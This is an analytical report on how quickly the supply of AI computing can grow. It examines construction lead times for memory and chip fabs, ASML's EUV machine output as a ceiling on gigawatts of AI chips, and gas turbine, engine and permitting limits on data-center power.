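SK hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju is the best-documented recent expansion, and its lead time depends heavily on which starting date is used. According to The Korea Times (2024), SK hynix announced the fab in 2022 and began construction that October. It stopped work in April 2023, during a slump in the memory market. In April 2024 its board decided to finish the building as a DRAM fab, with a target date of November 2025.

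The fab opened slightly early. In October 2025 SK hynix told investors it had started moving in equipment "after two years of construction", Asia Business Daily reported. The board had made its decision only eighteen months earlier, and the other six months match the period of work before the slump.

HBM production at M15X was due to begin in 2026, and the fab produced its first HBM less than two years after the 2024 decision. In October 2026, SK hynix expected it to reach full capacity by December, 32 months after that decision, or more than four years counting from 2022.

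Even the shorter figure depended on a head start. KED Global reports that SK hynix had already dug the foundations for a planned NAND plant, and the site is next to an existing fab. M15X was supposed to make 100,000 wafers a month. If that is still its full capacity, it could supply the memory for about 7 GW of AI computing a year, at Patel's estimate of 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt.

### New buildings and new sites

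SK hynix is building a fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, on a site that had none. The company chose the site in 2019, its board approved the first building in July 2024, and construction started early in 2025. By November 2026 the frame was finished and the first phase was over 85 percent complete, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. The first clean room should open in February 2027, and volume production should start in the fourth quarter of that year.

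The Yongin fab will not add much memory when it opens. SK hynix's first order is for equipment to process only about 20,000 wafers a month, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). That would supply about 1.4 GW a year, a fifth of what M15X could supply at the planned rate. The building's second phase is not due for completion until June 2028.

Micron's new fab in Idaho has taken longer still. Micron announced it in September 2022, and three years later it expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027. By December 2025, Micron had raised its spending plans, sped up equipment orders and moved the date to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). The extra effort saved perhaps three to six months on a project of nearly five years.

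Micron is adding a building at its Hiroshima plant. Nikkei reported the plan in November 2025, and Micron expects to move in equipment in the second half of 2028. Yongin needs eight to ten months to go from opening its clean room to producing its first volume wafers. At that pace, the new Hiroshima building would start production in 2029.

In January 2026, Micron announced a deal to buy a chip factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the local manufacturer PSMC. The factory already had a clean room, which saves construction time, but Micron still has to install its own equipment. It said it expected significant DRAM output from the second half of 2027.

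In November 2025, Samsung also resumed work on a fifth line at its Pyeongtaek campus, which it had paused in early 2024 while preparing the ground. It plans to begin operations there in 2028. Its first fab at Yongin, on a separate site from SK hynix's, should open in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026).

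The table counts from the decision or public announcement to first output. Dates after November 2026 are plans, and plans can slip.

| Project | Site | Decision or announcement | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Tainan, packaging | Bought display factory | August 2024 | Second half of 2025 (target) | 1–1.5 years |
| TSMC Chiayi, packaging | New site | March 2024 | June 2026 or 2027 | 2–3 years |
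| Micron Tongluo | Bought chip factory | January 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 1.5–2 years |
| SK hynix M15X | Excavated site beside a fab | April 2024 | 2026 | Under 2 years |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek, fifth line | Paused project on existing campus | November 2025 | 2028 | 2–3 years |
| SK hynix Yongin, first fab | New site | July 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 3.3 years |
| Micron Hiroshima | New building at existing plant | November 2025 | About 2029 | 3.5 years or more |
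| Micron Idaho | New fab beside company headquarters | September 2022 | Mid-2027 | 4.8 years |
| Samsung Yongin, first fab | New site | March 2023 | 2029 | About 6 years |

For both packaging and memory, buying a usable building instead of constructing one saves at least a year. Micron should get its first wafers from Tongluo before it starts installing equipment in Hiroshima, although it announced the two projects only two months apart. However, few such buildings are for sale, and each purchase leaves fewer for later expansions.

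### Does "two to four years" fit?

For packaging, the range fits new sites such as Chiayi but is too long for new lines in an existing building. Tools take seven to nine months to arrive, and installing and qualifying them takes some months more, so a company with spare clean-room space can expand in roughly a year. TSMC's purchase in Tainan suggests that even finding and converting a building adds only a few months.

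For memory, an estimate of two to four years is reasonable at a prepared site but too short for many other sites. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights told a seminar in September 2026 that expanding a memory fab takes more than three years. The long projects in the table support his figure, and most of their times run only to first output. M15X, an easy case, took most of another year to reach full capacity.

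Lead times are much longer if they include preparing the site. SK hynix's Yongin fab will produce its first wafers more than eight years after the company chose the location. South Korea now wants to prepare another industrial area, in the southwest, in under five years. If a fab there took as long to build as the one at Yongin, it would open nearly eight years after the area was chosen.

Extra spending has a limited effect on this part of the schedule. *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Korean government hopes to open new fabs at least two years sooner by speeding up approvals and infrastructure. That would save several times as much time as Micron's extra spending did in Idaho.

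Memory makers are also trying to shorten the wait for new capacity by starting construction before they know how much they will need. SK hynix plans to build the frames of its new fabs early, then open clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand becomes clearer. Micron is doing something similar. Its finance chief, Mark Murphy, said in September 2026 that most of the increase in its spending would go on buildings because new sites have such long lead times. Customers have reduced the risk by committing $32 billion to Micron under long-term contracts, mostly as cash deposits.

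Having an empty building ready shortens expansion. At Yongin, the first volume wafers come about sixteen months after the first equipment orders, but 3.3 years after the board's approval. If need grows 2.5-fold a year and planned capacity grows 1.5-fold, the shortfall formula gives 5.4 for a delay of 3.3 years and 2.0 for sixteen months. The strategy works only if SK hynix puts up enough empty buildings, and it doubts that it can. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has brought forward completion of the whole Yongin cluster by 12 years but warned that this will still not meet demand.

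The next large addition of capacity, SK hynix's second Yongin fab, will deliver wafers at the end of 2029 if it takes as long as the first Yongin fab. SK hynix's board approved it in August 2026, along with a plant in Cheongju called M17, at a combined cost of 54 trillion won, according to *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자* (권, 2026). M17 will make NAND, according to *Investment to Reach the High 40 Trillion Won Range This Year* (Song and Choi, 2026), so it will not directly add HBM.

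### Why packaging recovered first

Shorter lead times are part of the explanation. TSMC could fit out existing buildings with tools that took less than a year to arrive, while memory makers had run out of clean-room space. SK hynix said it revived M15X because of this shortage.

Demand for memory also grew faster than demand for packaging, since newer accelerators carry more memory but still need only one package each. HBM uses about three times as many wafers per bit as standard DRAM, so each extra gigabyte took up a lot of fab capacity.

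Supply also depended on when companies decided to build. TSMC was expanding packaging quickly from 2022, whereas SK hynix stopped work on M15X for a year from April 2023, just as the AI boom was beginning. Without that pause, the building could have been ready around October 2024, shortly before HBM became the main bottleneck. It might have opened as a NAND plant, as planned, but SK hynix could have converted it much faster than it could build another. One fab would not have met all the demand, but some of the 2025 shortage resulted from the pause rather than from construction time alone.

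## Chip fabs and lithography machines

TSMC makes nearly all the processors in AI accelerators, and its new fabs take about as long to build as the slower memory projects. These build times hardly mattered early in the AI boom, because phones and PCs used most of the advanced wafers and AI chip designers could take over some of that supply. Little is left for them to take over in the process that AI chips are now moving to, so further growth must come from new fabs. All of these need EUV machines from ASML, which ships little more than one a week.

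### Building a fab

TSMC's first plant in Arizona gives a rough time for each stage, from the announcement to volume production of 4-nanometer chips.

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | May 2020 to spring 2021 | About 11 months |
| Building and clean room, until the first tools arrive | Spring 2021 to December 2022 | About 20 months |
| Installing tools and qualifying the process | December 2022 to late 2024 | About 2 years |
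| Total to first volume production | May 2020 to late 2024 | About 4.5 years |

The first stage can take much longer. Epoch AI notes that federal environmental reviews averaged around 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, but expects them to delay fabs less now.

Fabs are slow to build mainly because of the clean room, which needs filters to remove dust that would ruin the chips and a floor that hardly vibrates. The tools go in once the clean room is ready. Installing an EUV machine takes many more months, Patel says, because ASML assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it there.

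Engineers then qualify the process by running test wafers until enough of the chips work. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 rounds of printing, and a fab typically needs a day to a day and a half for each, so a wafer takes 10 to 15 weeks to finish. Engineers can test single steps faster, but they learn only a few times a year whether a correction works in a finished chip, which is one reason the ramp takes so long.

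In July 2023 TSMC said it had too few skilled workers to install equipment in Arizona, and it postponed production from 2024 to 2025. Production began slightly ahead of the new date, about three and a half years after construction started. TSMC's 5-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, reached volume production 27 months after groundbreaking in January 2018.

John VerWey of Georgetown University compared how long fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020 took from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 736 days in the United States, 654 in Taiwan, 620 in South Korea and 584 in Japan. American fabs have become slower to build, and Epoch AI gives a figure of about 2.5 years for 2010 to 2020. The averages include many fabs that were simpler than a leading-edge one, so they probably understate the time it takes to build the plants that AI needs.

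In January 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. The company's 2026 spending would therefore add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. Its second Arizona plant will take longer, counting from its announcement in December 2022. The building was ready in 2025, but TSMC planned to start volume production only in the second half of 2027.

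Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a new site fits both Arizona plants. Two to three years, plus the time to ramp up production, is more realistic in a Taiwanese science park that already has land, water and power.

### Upgrading an existing fab

Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a fab takes about two years, because the building is already there. The new equipment, much of it from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and ramping up production take the rest of the time.

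Epoch AI made that estimate in 2025, and it now looks optimistic for any upgrade that needs more EUV machines. By July 2026, ASML had orders for nearly all the standard EUV machines it could make in 2027 (ASML, 2026). A chipmaker that ordered one then, without a place already in the queue, would probably wait about 18 months to begin installing it. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that some customers have started asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

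The machines also need clean-room space, and TSMC is short of it. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years, because it must first build and equip new clean rooms. TSMC has been moving some steps of the 3-nanometer process to other fabs, so SemiAnalysis expected 3-nanometer lines to run at over 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

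Converting lines from an older process would avoid the wait for a building and could relieve one shortage, but it could worsen a shortage of the chips those lines make now. ASML says chipmakers are also investing in 5- and 4-nanometer capacity, because AI products need those chips too.

In a boom, the shortfall grows much larger while suppliers build a new site than while they upgrade an existing one. If the need for wafers grows 2.5-fold a year and suppliers planned for 1.5-fold growth, the shortfall formula gives 2.8 for a two-year upgrade and about 10 for a new site that takes four and a half years.

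### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Neither kind of expansion was urgent in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue for each process that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers. TSMC's fabs were busy, but it could give AI companies wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones. AI's supply could have tripled if all other buyers together had given up a quarter of theirs.

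Chip designers compete for these wafers mainly by committing early and firmly, because TSMC doesn't simply sell its capacity to the highest bidder. Patel says Nvidia could not cancel its early orders, and it may have paid deposits too. TSMC also prefers customers whose demand looks stable. According to Patel, it would rather make Amazon's Graviton, an ordinary server processor, than Amazon's Trainium accelerator, even though both use the 3-nanometer process.

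Most of the room for reallocation is disappearing as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Patel says Apple took the vast majority of 3-nanometer wafers in 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, describes the shortage that followed. The Decoder reports that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026, and that SemiAnalysis expects this share to reach 86 percent in 2027. These shares cover only the 3-nanometer process, while the 11 percent covers all leading-edge wafers, so comparing them overstates the increase.

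Expensive memory has weakened demand for phones, so phone makers need fewer processors, and TSMC can use some of their production lines for AI chips instead. Apple is also freeing capacity by moving its newest chips to the 2-nanometer process.

Raising AI's share from 60 to 86 percent would give it 43 percent more 3-nanometer wafers even if TSMC's total output did not grow. For AI's supply to grow 2.5-fold in the year, TSMC would also have to raise total output by about 74 percent. After that, taking every remaining wafer from other customers would add only 16 percent to AI's supply. Patel's view that no wafers are left to take is therefore slightly too strong for 2027, but about right for the years after.

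The 2-nanometer process could reopen this route for a while. Patel says that it suits only mobile chips now, but that AI chips will move to it later. Phone makers will probably hold much of the capacity at that point, and AI designers could start taking it from them.

Some designers could also turn to Samsung or Intel. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is 110 to 120 percent of available capacity. That would be a much milder shortage than in memory, and Samsung and Intel could close it with a modest contribution. But a designer has to rework a chip before another company can make it, which can easily take a year or more.

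TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, has said that chips are now holding back data centers more than power is. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he asked cloud companies about their electricity, and they told him that they had started working on it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Cloud companies have a reason to tell their chip supplier this, because they want it to make more chips. Power is still the constraint at Meta's Hyperion campus, where finished halls are waiting for power plants.

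### What an EUV machine does

To print one layer of a chip, a fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light on it through a mask, a kind of stencil. Other machines then etch the pattern or add material before the next layer. About 20 of the 70 layers on a 3-nanometer wafer have features so fine that they need EUV light.

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine makes its light from tiny droplets of molten tin. A laser hits each droplet three times, twice to shape it and once to heat it until it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions as the machine scans an area of 26 by 33 millimeters. The wafer then shifts, and the machine prints the next area. Each layer has to line up with the ones below to within about 3 nanometers.

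A *pass* is one trip of a wafer through a lithography machine to print one layer. The number of passes the machines can make, together with the number AI chips need, sets a ceiling on how much AI computing the world can produce.

### From EUV machines to gigawatts

Patel calculated in March 2026 that making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million lithography passes. The 55,000 3-nanometer wafers need 20 passes each, or 1.1 million in total, and the 5-nanometer and memory wafers account for the rest.

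A machine prints about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so in a year it makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes

Two million divided by 591,000 is 3.4, which Patel rounds to three and a half machines per gigawatt. If the 700 machines that Patel expects by 2030 printed nothing except AI chips, they could supply

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

Sam Altman has talked of OpenAI adding a gigawatt a week by then, or 52 GW a year. That is about a quarter of the total, a share Patel considers reasonable for OpenAI. But Anthropic and Google will probably want similar amounts, and phones and PCs also need some of the machines.

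The same figures imply that EUV machines are not the limit today. Making 20 GW of AI chips, the capacity Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, would occupy 70 machines, about a quarter of the 250 to 300 now installed. If demand grew 2.5-fold a year from there, it would reach 125 GW in 2028 and 313 GW in 2029. All the machines together could supply roughly 134 GW in 2028 and 160 GW in 2029. This fits Patel's forecast that ASML will become the bottleneck in 2028 or 2029. If demand only doubled each year, the machines would become the limit about a year later.

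### Checking the steps

The number of passes assumed for a 3-nanometer wafer is about right. The blog Live in the Future gives 25 for TSMC's first version of the process and about 19 for the cheaper version that followed. Its forecast for 2-nanometer wafers is 20 to 22, so moving to that process would not change the result much.

Patel doesn't break down the other 0.9 million passes. If a 5-nanometer wafer needs about 14, the 6,000 wafers of that type account for only about 84,000. That leaves nearly five passes for each of the 170,000 memory wafers. Some memory makers use fewer EUV layers than that, but ASML says the number is rising as they replace several exposures on older machines with a single EUV exposure.

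The figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt is harder to check because it depends on Nvidia's designs and yields. In the interview, the host guesses that TSMC makes about 150,000 3-nanometer wafers a month. If AI gets just under 60 percent of them, that is about 1.1 million wafers a year, enough for 19 or 20 GW. This check is loose because many of the chips going into data centers in 2026 come from older processes, but it suggests that the figure is the right order of magnitude.

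ASML (2026) rates its current lithography machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. At that speed, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could supply over 600 GW a year.

Patel's lower figure is still more believable. ASML rates its machines at a certain dose of light, and fabs often use more to get sharper patterns, which slows the machines. Machines also wait for wafers and sometimes have to repeat a layer. Under a rule ASML published in 2018, cited by Live in the Future, one machine can print a single layer on 45,000 wafers a month. That is 540,000 passes a year, only 9 percent below Patel's figure, although machines have become faster since then.

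The number of machines in use also suggests that they make far fewer passes than their rated speed would allow. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* counts about 280 worldwide, which could make about 500 million passes a year if they ran at their rated speed 90 percent of the time. The host calculates that TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers need only 36 million. Memory and other processes need many more, but probably not enough to account for the rest. Idle machines are an unlikely explanation, because chipmakers would not be ordering so many new ones if most of the old ones were unused.

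The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the unrounded result of 207 GW.

| Change | AI chips per year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 207 GW |
| 45,000 passes a month per machine (ASML's 2018 rule) | 189 GW |
| 100 wafers an hour | 276 GW |
| 230 wafers an hour | 635 GW |
| 3 EUV passes per memory wafer instead of about 5 | 244 GW |
| 600 machines working | 177 GW |
| 860 machines working | 254 GW |
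| Half the machines' time used for AI | 103 GW |

Speed and AI's share matter most. Counting only 600 machines is reasonable because many of those delivered during 2030 will not be running until 2031, and the chips they print take months to reach a data center.

AI's share depends on how much other buyers will pay, which forecasters have to guess. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, uses Patel's machine count and assumes that AI gets half. The machines could then make 390 to 430 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031. The forecast itself is lower, at about 370 GW of AI computing in 2031, partly because memory and packaging will also limit production. These figures are totals over several years, so they are not comparable with Patel's 200 GW a year.

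### How quickly ASML can expand

An EUV machine has four main parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut. The mirrors and the stage that moves the wafer come from Europe. Patel thinks the supply chain has more than ten thousand companies, counting the suppliers' own suppliers.

The mirrors come from the German company Zeiss. Each is a stack of extremely thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and a small error in a layer or in the mirror's curve can ruin the image. Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so the 65 machines ASML plans to ship in 2026 need about 1,200. Zeiss makes too few mirrors to mass-produce them, but enough to keep all of its specialists busy. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work, and new ones need long training.

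Neither ASML nor Zeiss has tried to expand as fast as possible, partly because they have doubted that demand would last. Money is not the obstacle, because lithography machines are such a small part of the cost of AI computing that AI companies could easily pay ASML more.

ASML is expanding EUV production faster than Patel expected. In April 2026 it planned to make at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July it expected to make 65 in 2026 and to raise capacity by about 30 percent in 2027, and it was considering another 30 percent increase for 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that in October ASML said even this would not meet customers' demand in those two years, and that it was looking for ways to add more capacity.

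| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's plans, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | About 87 (interpolated) | About 110, if it goes ahead |
| 2030 | Slightly over 100 | Not announced |

ASML could therefore reach Patel's 2030 figure two years early. If output then stayed at 110 machines a year, the world would have about 755 at the end of 2030, enough for 216 GW a year by Patel's method. If output kept growing by 30 percent a year, the world would have about 860, as in the earlier table.

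Much of this growth seems to come from using existing factories better. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML needs no new clean-room space for it. The first steps of an expansion are often the easiest because they can use existing space, and later ones may be slower. ASML plans to expand at the Brainport Industries Campus in Eindhoven, where it held the press conference transcribed in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

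The new plans weaken Patel's claim that ASML's output is almost fixed until 2030, but don't remove the bottleneck. Even if output grew 30 percent a year, the number of machines in use would grow only about 26 percent a year, because the machines last so long.

Another supplier of EUV machines is unlikely to help by 2030. Patel expects Chinese companies to have working machines by then but not to make many of them, because ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production in fabs.

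### Faster machines

Patel leaves out future improvements in machine speed to keep the calculation simple. ASML offers owners of its current model an upgrade that raises output from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. For a fab with 100 of these machines, the upgrade adds about as much capacity as four or five new ones, without the wait for delivery or the need for more space. Nordqvist reports that ASML's sales from servicing and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

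The next model, rated at 260 wafers an hour, should start shipping in 2027 and reach full volume in 2028. ASML expects to reach at least 330 wafers an hour around the start of the next decade, helped by a light source with twice the power, but that is too late to add much capacity by 2030.

The effect of faster models on the 2030 ceiling depends on which machine Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour describes. If machines installed before 2026 are rated at 160 wafers an hour, those from 2026 and 2027 at 230, and later ones at 260, the average rating in 2030 would be about 214. If Patel's 75 is typical of the older machines, the average machine in 2030 would be a third faster than those, and the ceiling would rise to about 275 GW. If it describes the current model, the older machines would bring the average down, and the ceiling would be closer to 190 GW.

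ASML's High-NA machines print finer detail than standard machines, which could reduce the number of exposures a chip needs. Chipmakers have shown that one High-NA exposure can replace three or four standard ones for some layers, and Intel already uses the machines for some of its PC processors. But ASML sold only three in the first half of 2026. Each High-NA exposure also covers half the area of a standard one, which makes the machines harder to use for AI processors that fill the whole standard area.

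### Older processes

In the interview, the host asks why AI companies couldn't use 7-nanometer fabs, which don't need EUV because they can print each fine layer in several passes on older machines. Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 does 312 trillion operations a second, and a Blackwell chip does about three times as many in the same number format. Some of that improvement comes from better design, which Nvidia could apply to a new 7-nanometer chip.

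Patel replies that the real gap is much larger. Big models run on hundreds of chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so splitting the same work among more, weaker chips slows it down. Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as its predecessor, Hopper, when serving models such as DeepSeek's at 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second, although its raw speed is only two or three times as high.

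That example is weaker than it sounds, because Hopper and Blackwell are made with the same generation of manufacturing process. It shows how much design and networking matter, and Patel accepts that some advances in those areas would also work at 7 nanometers. A stronger objection is that older chips use more electricity for the same work, and electricity is also scarce.

Using 7-nanometer wafers for AI would also add only modest capacity. The host supposes that TSMC can make about as many of them as 3-nanometer wafers and that using them might add 50 or 100 GW. At Rubin's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 150,000 wafers a month would make about 33 GW a year, but only if every current customer gave up its supply. Each of those gigawatts would do much less computing than a gigawatt of Rubin. Patel thinks companies might use these wafers if they become desperate enough, but not on a large scale.

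### More computing from each wafer

Computing capacity can keep growing under a fixed limit in gigawatts, because newer chips do more with the same power and silicon. By Patel's figures, Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its accelerators every two years while the price rises by 50 to 100 percent. Some of the gain comes from putting more silicon in each accelerator, which uses more wafers. If price is a rough guide to the amount of silicon, performance per wafer improves by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 a year. Part of that improvement comes from calculating with less precise numbers, and precision can't be reduced indefinitely.

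The number of EUV machines in use should grow by 20 to 25 percent a year. With better chips, annual production of computing power would then grow about 1.5- to 2-fold a year, even if AI's share of the machines stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing has been growing 2.2-fold a year. AI companies can exceed the 1.5- to 2-fold rate while they take capacity from other users, but if AI already uses a quarter of the machines, its share can rise at most fourfold.

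## Power plants and on-site generation

Unlike a chipmaker that needs an EUV machine, a data-center developer that can't get a large gas turbine has alternatives, such as smaller turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and solar panels. Factories can increase their output of some of these quickly.

### Seven ways to generate electricity

A large gas turbine produces about 400 MW. Many plants also use its exhaust heat to run a steam turbine, and this *combined cycle* gets more electricity from the same gas. Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators. Piston engines for power plants range from modified truck engines to engines as large as those used in ships. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

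| Source of power | Size of one unit | Time without a queue | Queue in late 2026 | Expansion of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | About 400 MW | About 3.5 years for a whole plant | Delivery in 2031 | GE Vernova plans 50% more by 2030 |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–115 MW | Months for mobile units, about 3 years for a permanent plant | First free slots after 2030 | Little separate data |
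| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | 1–2 years (rule of thumb) | Shorter than for turbines | INNIO plans almost to triple output by 2030 |
| Fuel cells | Small modules in banks | Months | Short so far | Bloom Energy planned to double output by the end of 2026 |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | About 2 years | Little | Panel factories already have spare capacity |
| Nuclear restart | 600–850 MW | 3 years or more | None | Three American plants at most |
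| New large reactor | About 1,100 MW | About 10 years | Little | A decade or more |

Nuclear power can add little before 2030. In September 2024 Constellation agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft by 2028, and it later moved the target up to 2027. NextEra aims to restart Duane Arnold in Iowa for Google in early 2029. These two and Palisades in Michigan are the only recently closed American plants that owners have tried to revive, and together they would produce a little over 2 GW. The first new reactor at Vogtle in Georgia, the last new American plant, took more than ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. Smaller reactors may be faster to build, but their supply chains are unlikely to mature soon enough to meet near-term AI demand.

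### How much of the turbine wait is queue

GE Vernova's gas turbine queue has kept growing since the summer. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's third-quarter results, reports that it signed contracts for 52 GW of turbines in the first nine months of 2026. That is 2.6 times what its factories can make in a year. The company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of December, up from 83 GW a year earlier. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter, so more of the queue is now hard to cancel.

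GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*, and 30 GW a year by 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will make about 103 GW from 2027 to 2030 and finish the remaining 27 GW in the queue late in 2031. A customer who joins the queue at the end of 2026 would therefore wait about 4.9 years.

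How much of this lead time is spent in the queue depends on how long a turbine takes to make. The fastest delivery reported by any manufacturer is 36 months. Production therefore takes at most three years, and probably less, since that manufacturer probably had other orders too. That leaves at least 1.9 years in the queue. If a turbine takes eighteen months to make, which is an assumption, the queue is 3.4 years, or 70 percent of the total.

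The queue has grown faster than the company expected. In December 2025 its backlog stretched into 2029, and its chief executive predicted that it would be sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026. Utility Dive reports that by July the company was already taking reservations for 2031.

Buyers are also paying more. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, links the increase to customers reserving factory slots years ahead. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50 percent higher than in 2025. If its output rises from 20 to 24 GW by 2028, the supply elasticity over about two years is

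20 ÷ 50 = 0.4

By 2030, with output of 30 GW, the elasticity of turbine supply would be 1.0. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that one year's price rise caused the whole expansion and that GE Vernova meets its plans. Even so, they are well above the one-year elasticity of memory supply, which was about 0.09.

Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are also expanding, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, according to Sonal Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American turbine orders.

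### Why the group is more elastic than large turbines

When several technologies can do the same job, the elasticity of their combined supply is an average of their separate elasticities, weighted by output:

E = s₁E₁ + s₂E₂ + … 

where each s is one technology's share of current output. A fast-growing supplier with a small share raises the average only slightly at first, but its share increases as it grows.

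INNIO, which makes Jenbacher piston engines, expects to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030, or about 23 percent a year, twice GE Vernova's rate. Together the two companies would grow from 23.5 to 40 GW a year, a rise of 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for GE Vernova alone. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

The supply of engines can expand faster than the supply of turbines, partly because engines are small and made in large numbers. Data centers also face less competition for engines because utilities, which compete with developers for turbines, buy far fewer engines, according to Holbrook and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis. The number of manufacturers with large data-center orders for off-grid power has risen from 12 to 22 in a year, and most of the growth has come from engine makers.

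Buyers can also purchase turbine delivery slots from one another. About 20 percent of GE Vernova's hundred or so gas customers are data-center operators, so most buyers ahead in the queue want turbines for other uses. Some buyers ordered turbines and paid deposits without having a site, and a resale market has developed. In the clearest public example, a delivery slot sold for 16 percent above the original contract price, or 46 percent including all costs. The buyer of a resold slot gets a turbine within a couple of years instead of five.

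The technologies share some inputs, which limits how far they can expand together. Turbines, engines and most fuel cells need a gas supply, and all seven technologies need switchgear and usually transformers. If these inputs run short, adding more kinds of generator doesn't help.

### 75 GW of orders and 3 GW running

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm orders for behind-the-meter AI power, about 20 GW of which were placed in the second quarter. The count excludes announced projects with no equipment on order, which add up to a much larger total. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States by the end of the year. It has an interest in the trend because it sells this data and recommended on-site gas before most analysts did, and outsiders can't check its list of projects.

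The two figures aren't directly comparable because orders are counted by the generators' rated output, and a site that can't rely on the grid needs spare machines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, plans 2.45 GW for 1.3 GW. At those ratios, 75 GW of equipment could power 40 to 50 GW of IT capacity, and 3 GW is 6 to 8 percent of that.

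SemiAnalysis expects running capacity to at least double every year for several years. If it exactly doubled each year, it would reach 48 GW at the end of 2030, so existing orders are enough for about four years of growth at that pace.

Most of the large AI companies now buy on-site power. Microsoft signed for over 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, which had been the most reluctant, is installing 930 MW of aircraft-derived turbines at an off-grid campus in Armstrong County, Texas, and 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells in Wyoming. Anthropic and Meta have each ordered 300–500 MW from Enchanted Rock, whose half-megawatt generators use a V12 gas engine.

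Many of these sites will connect to the grid eventually. Some run on their own generators until the utility can connect them, then keep the generators as backup, as xAI did at Colossus 1. Others plan to run on their own power permanently and use the grid when their generators fail.

### Air permits

Developers need an air permit for anything that burns gas, and getting one can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Regulators look at a plant's potential emissions, meaning what it would emit running at full output all year. A typical turbine or engine plant needs a full federal review, with air-quality modeling and public comment, if those emissions exceed 250 tons a year of any one pollutant.

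A gigawatt campus reaches that limit easily. With good pollution controls, a plant might emit 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the limit corresponds to

250 tons ÷ (0.10 g × 8,760 hours) ≈ 259 MW

The limit is lower in areas with polluted air. In Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons, which the same plant would reach at about 26 MW.

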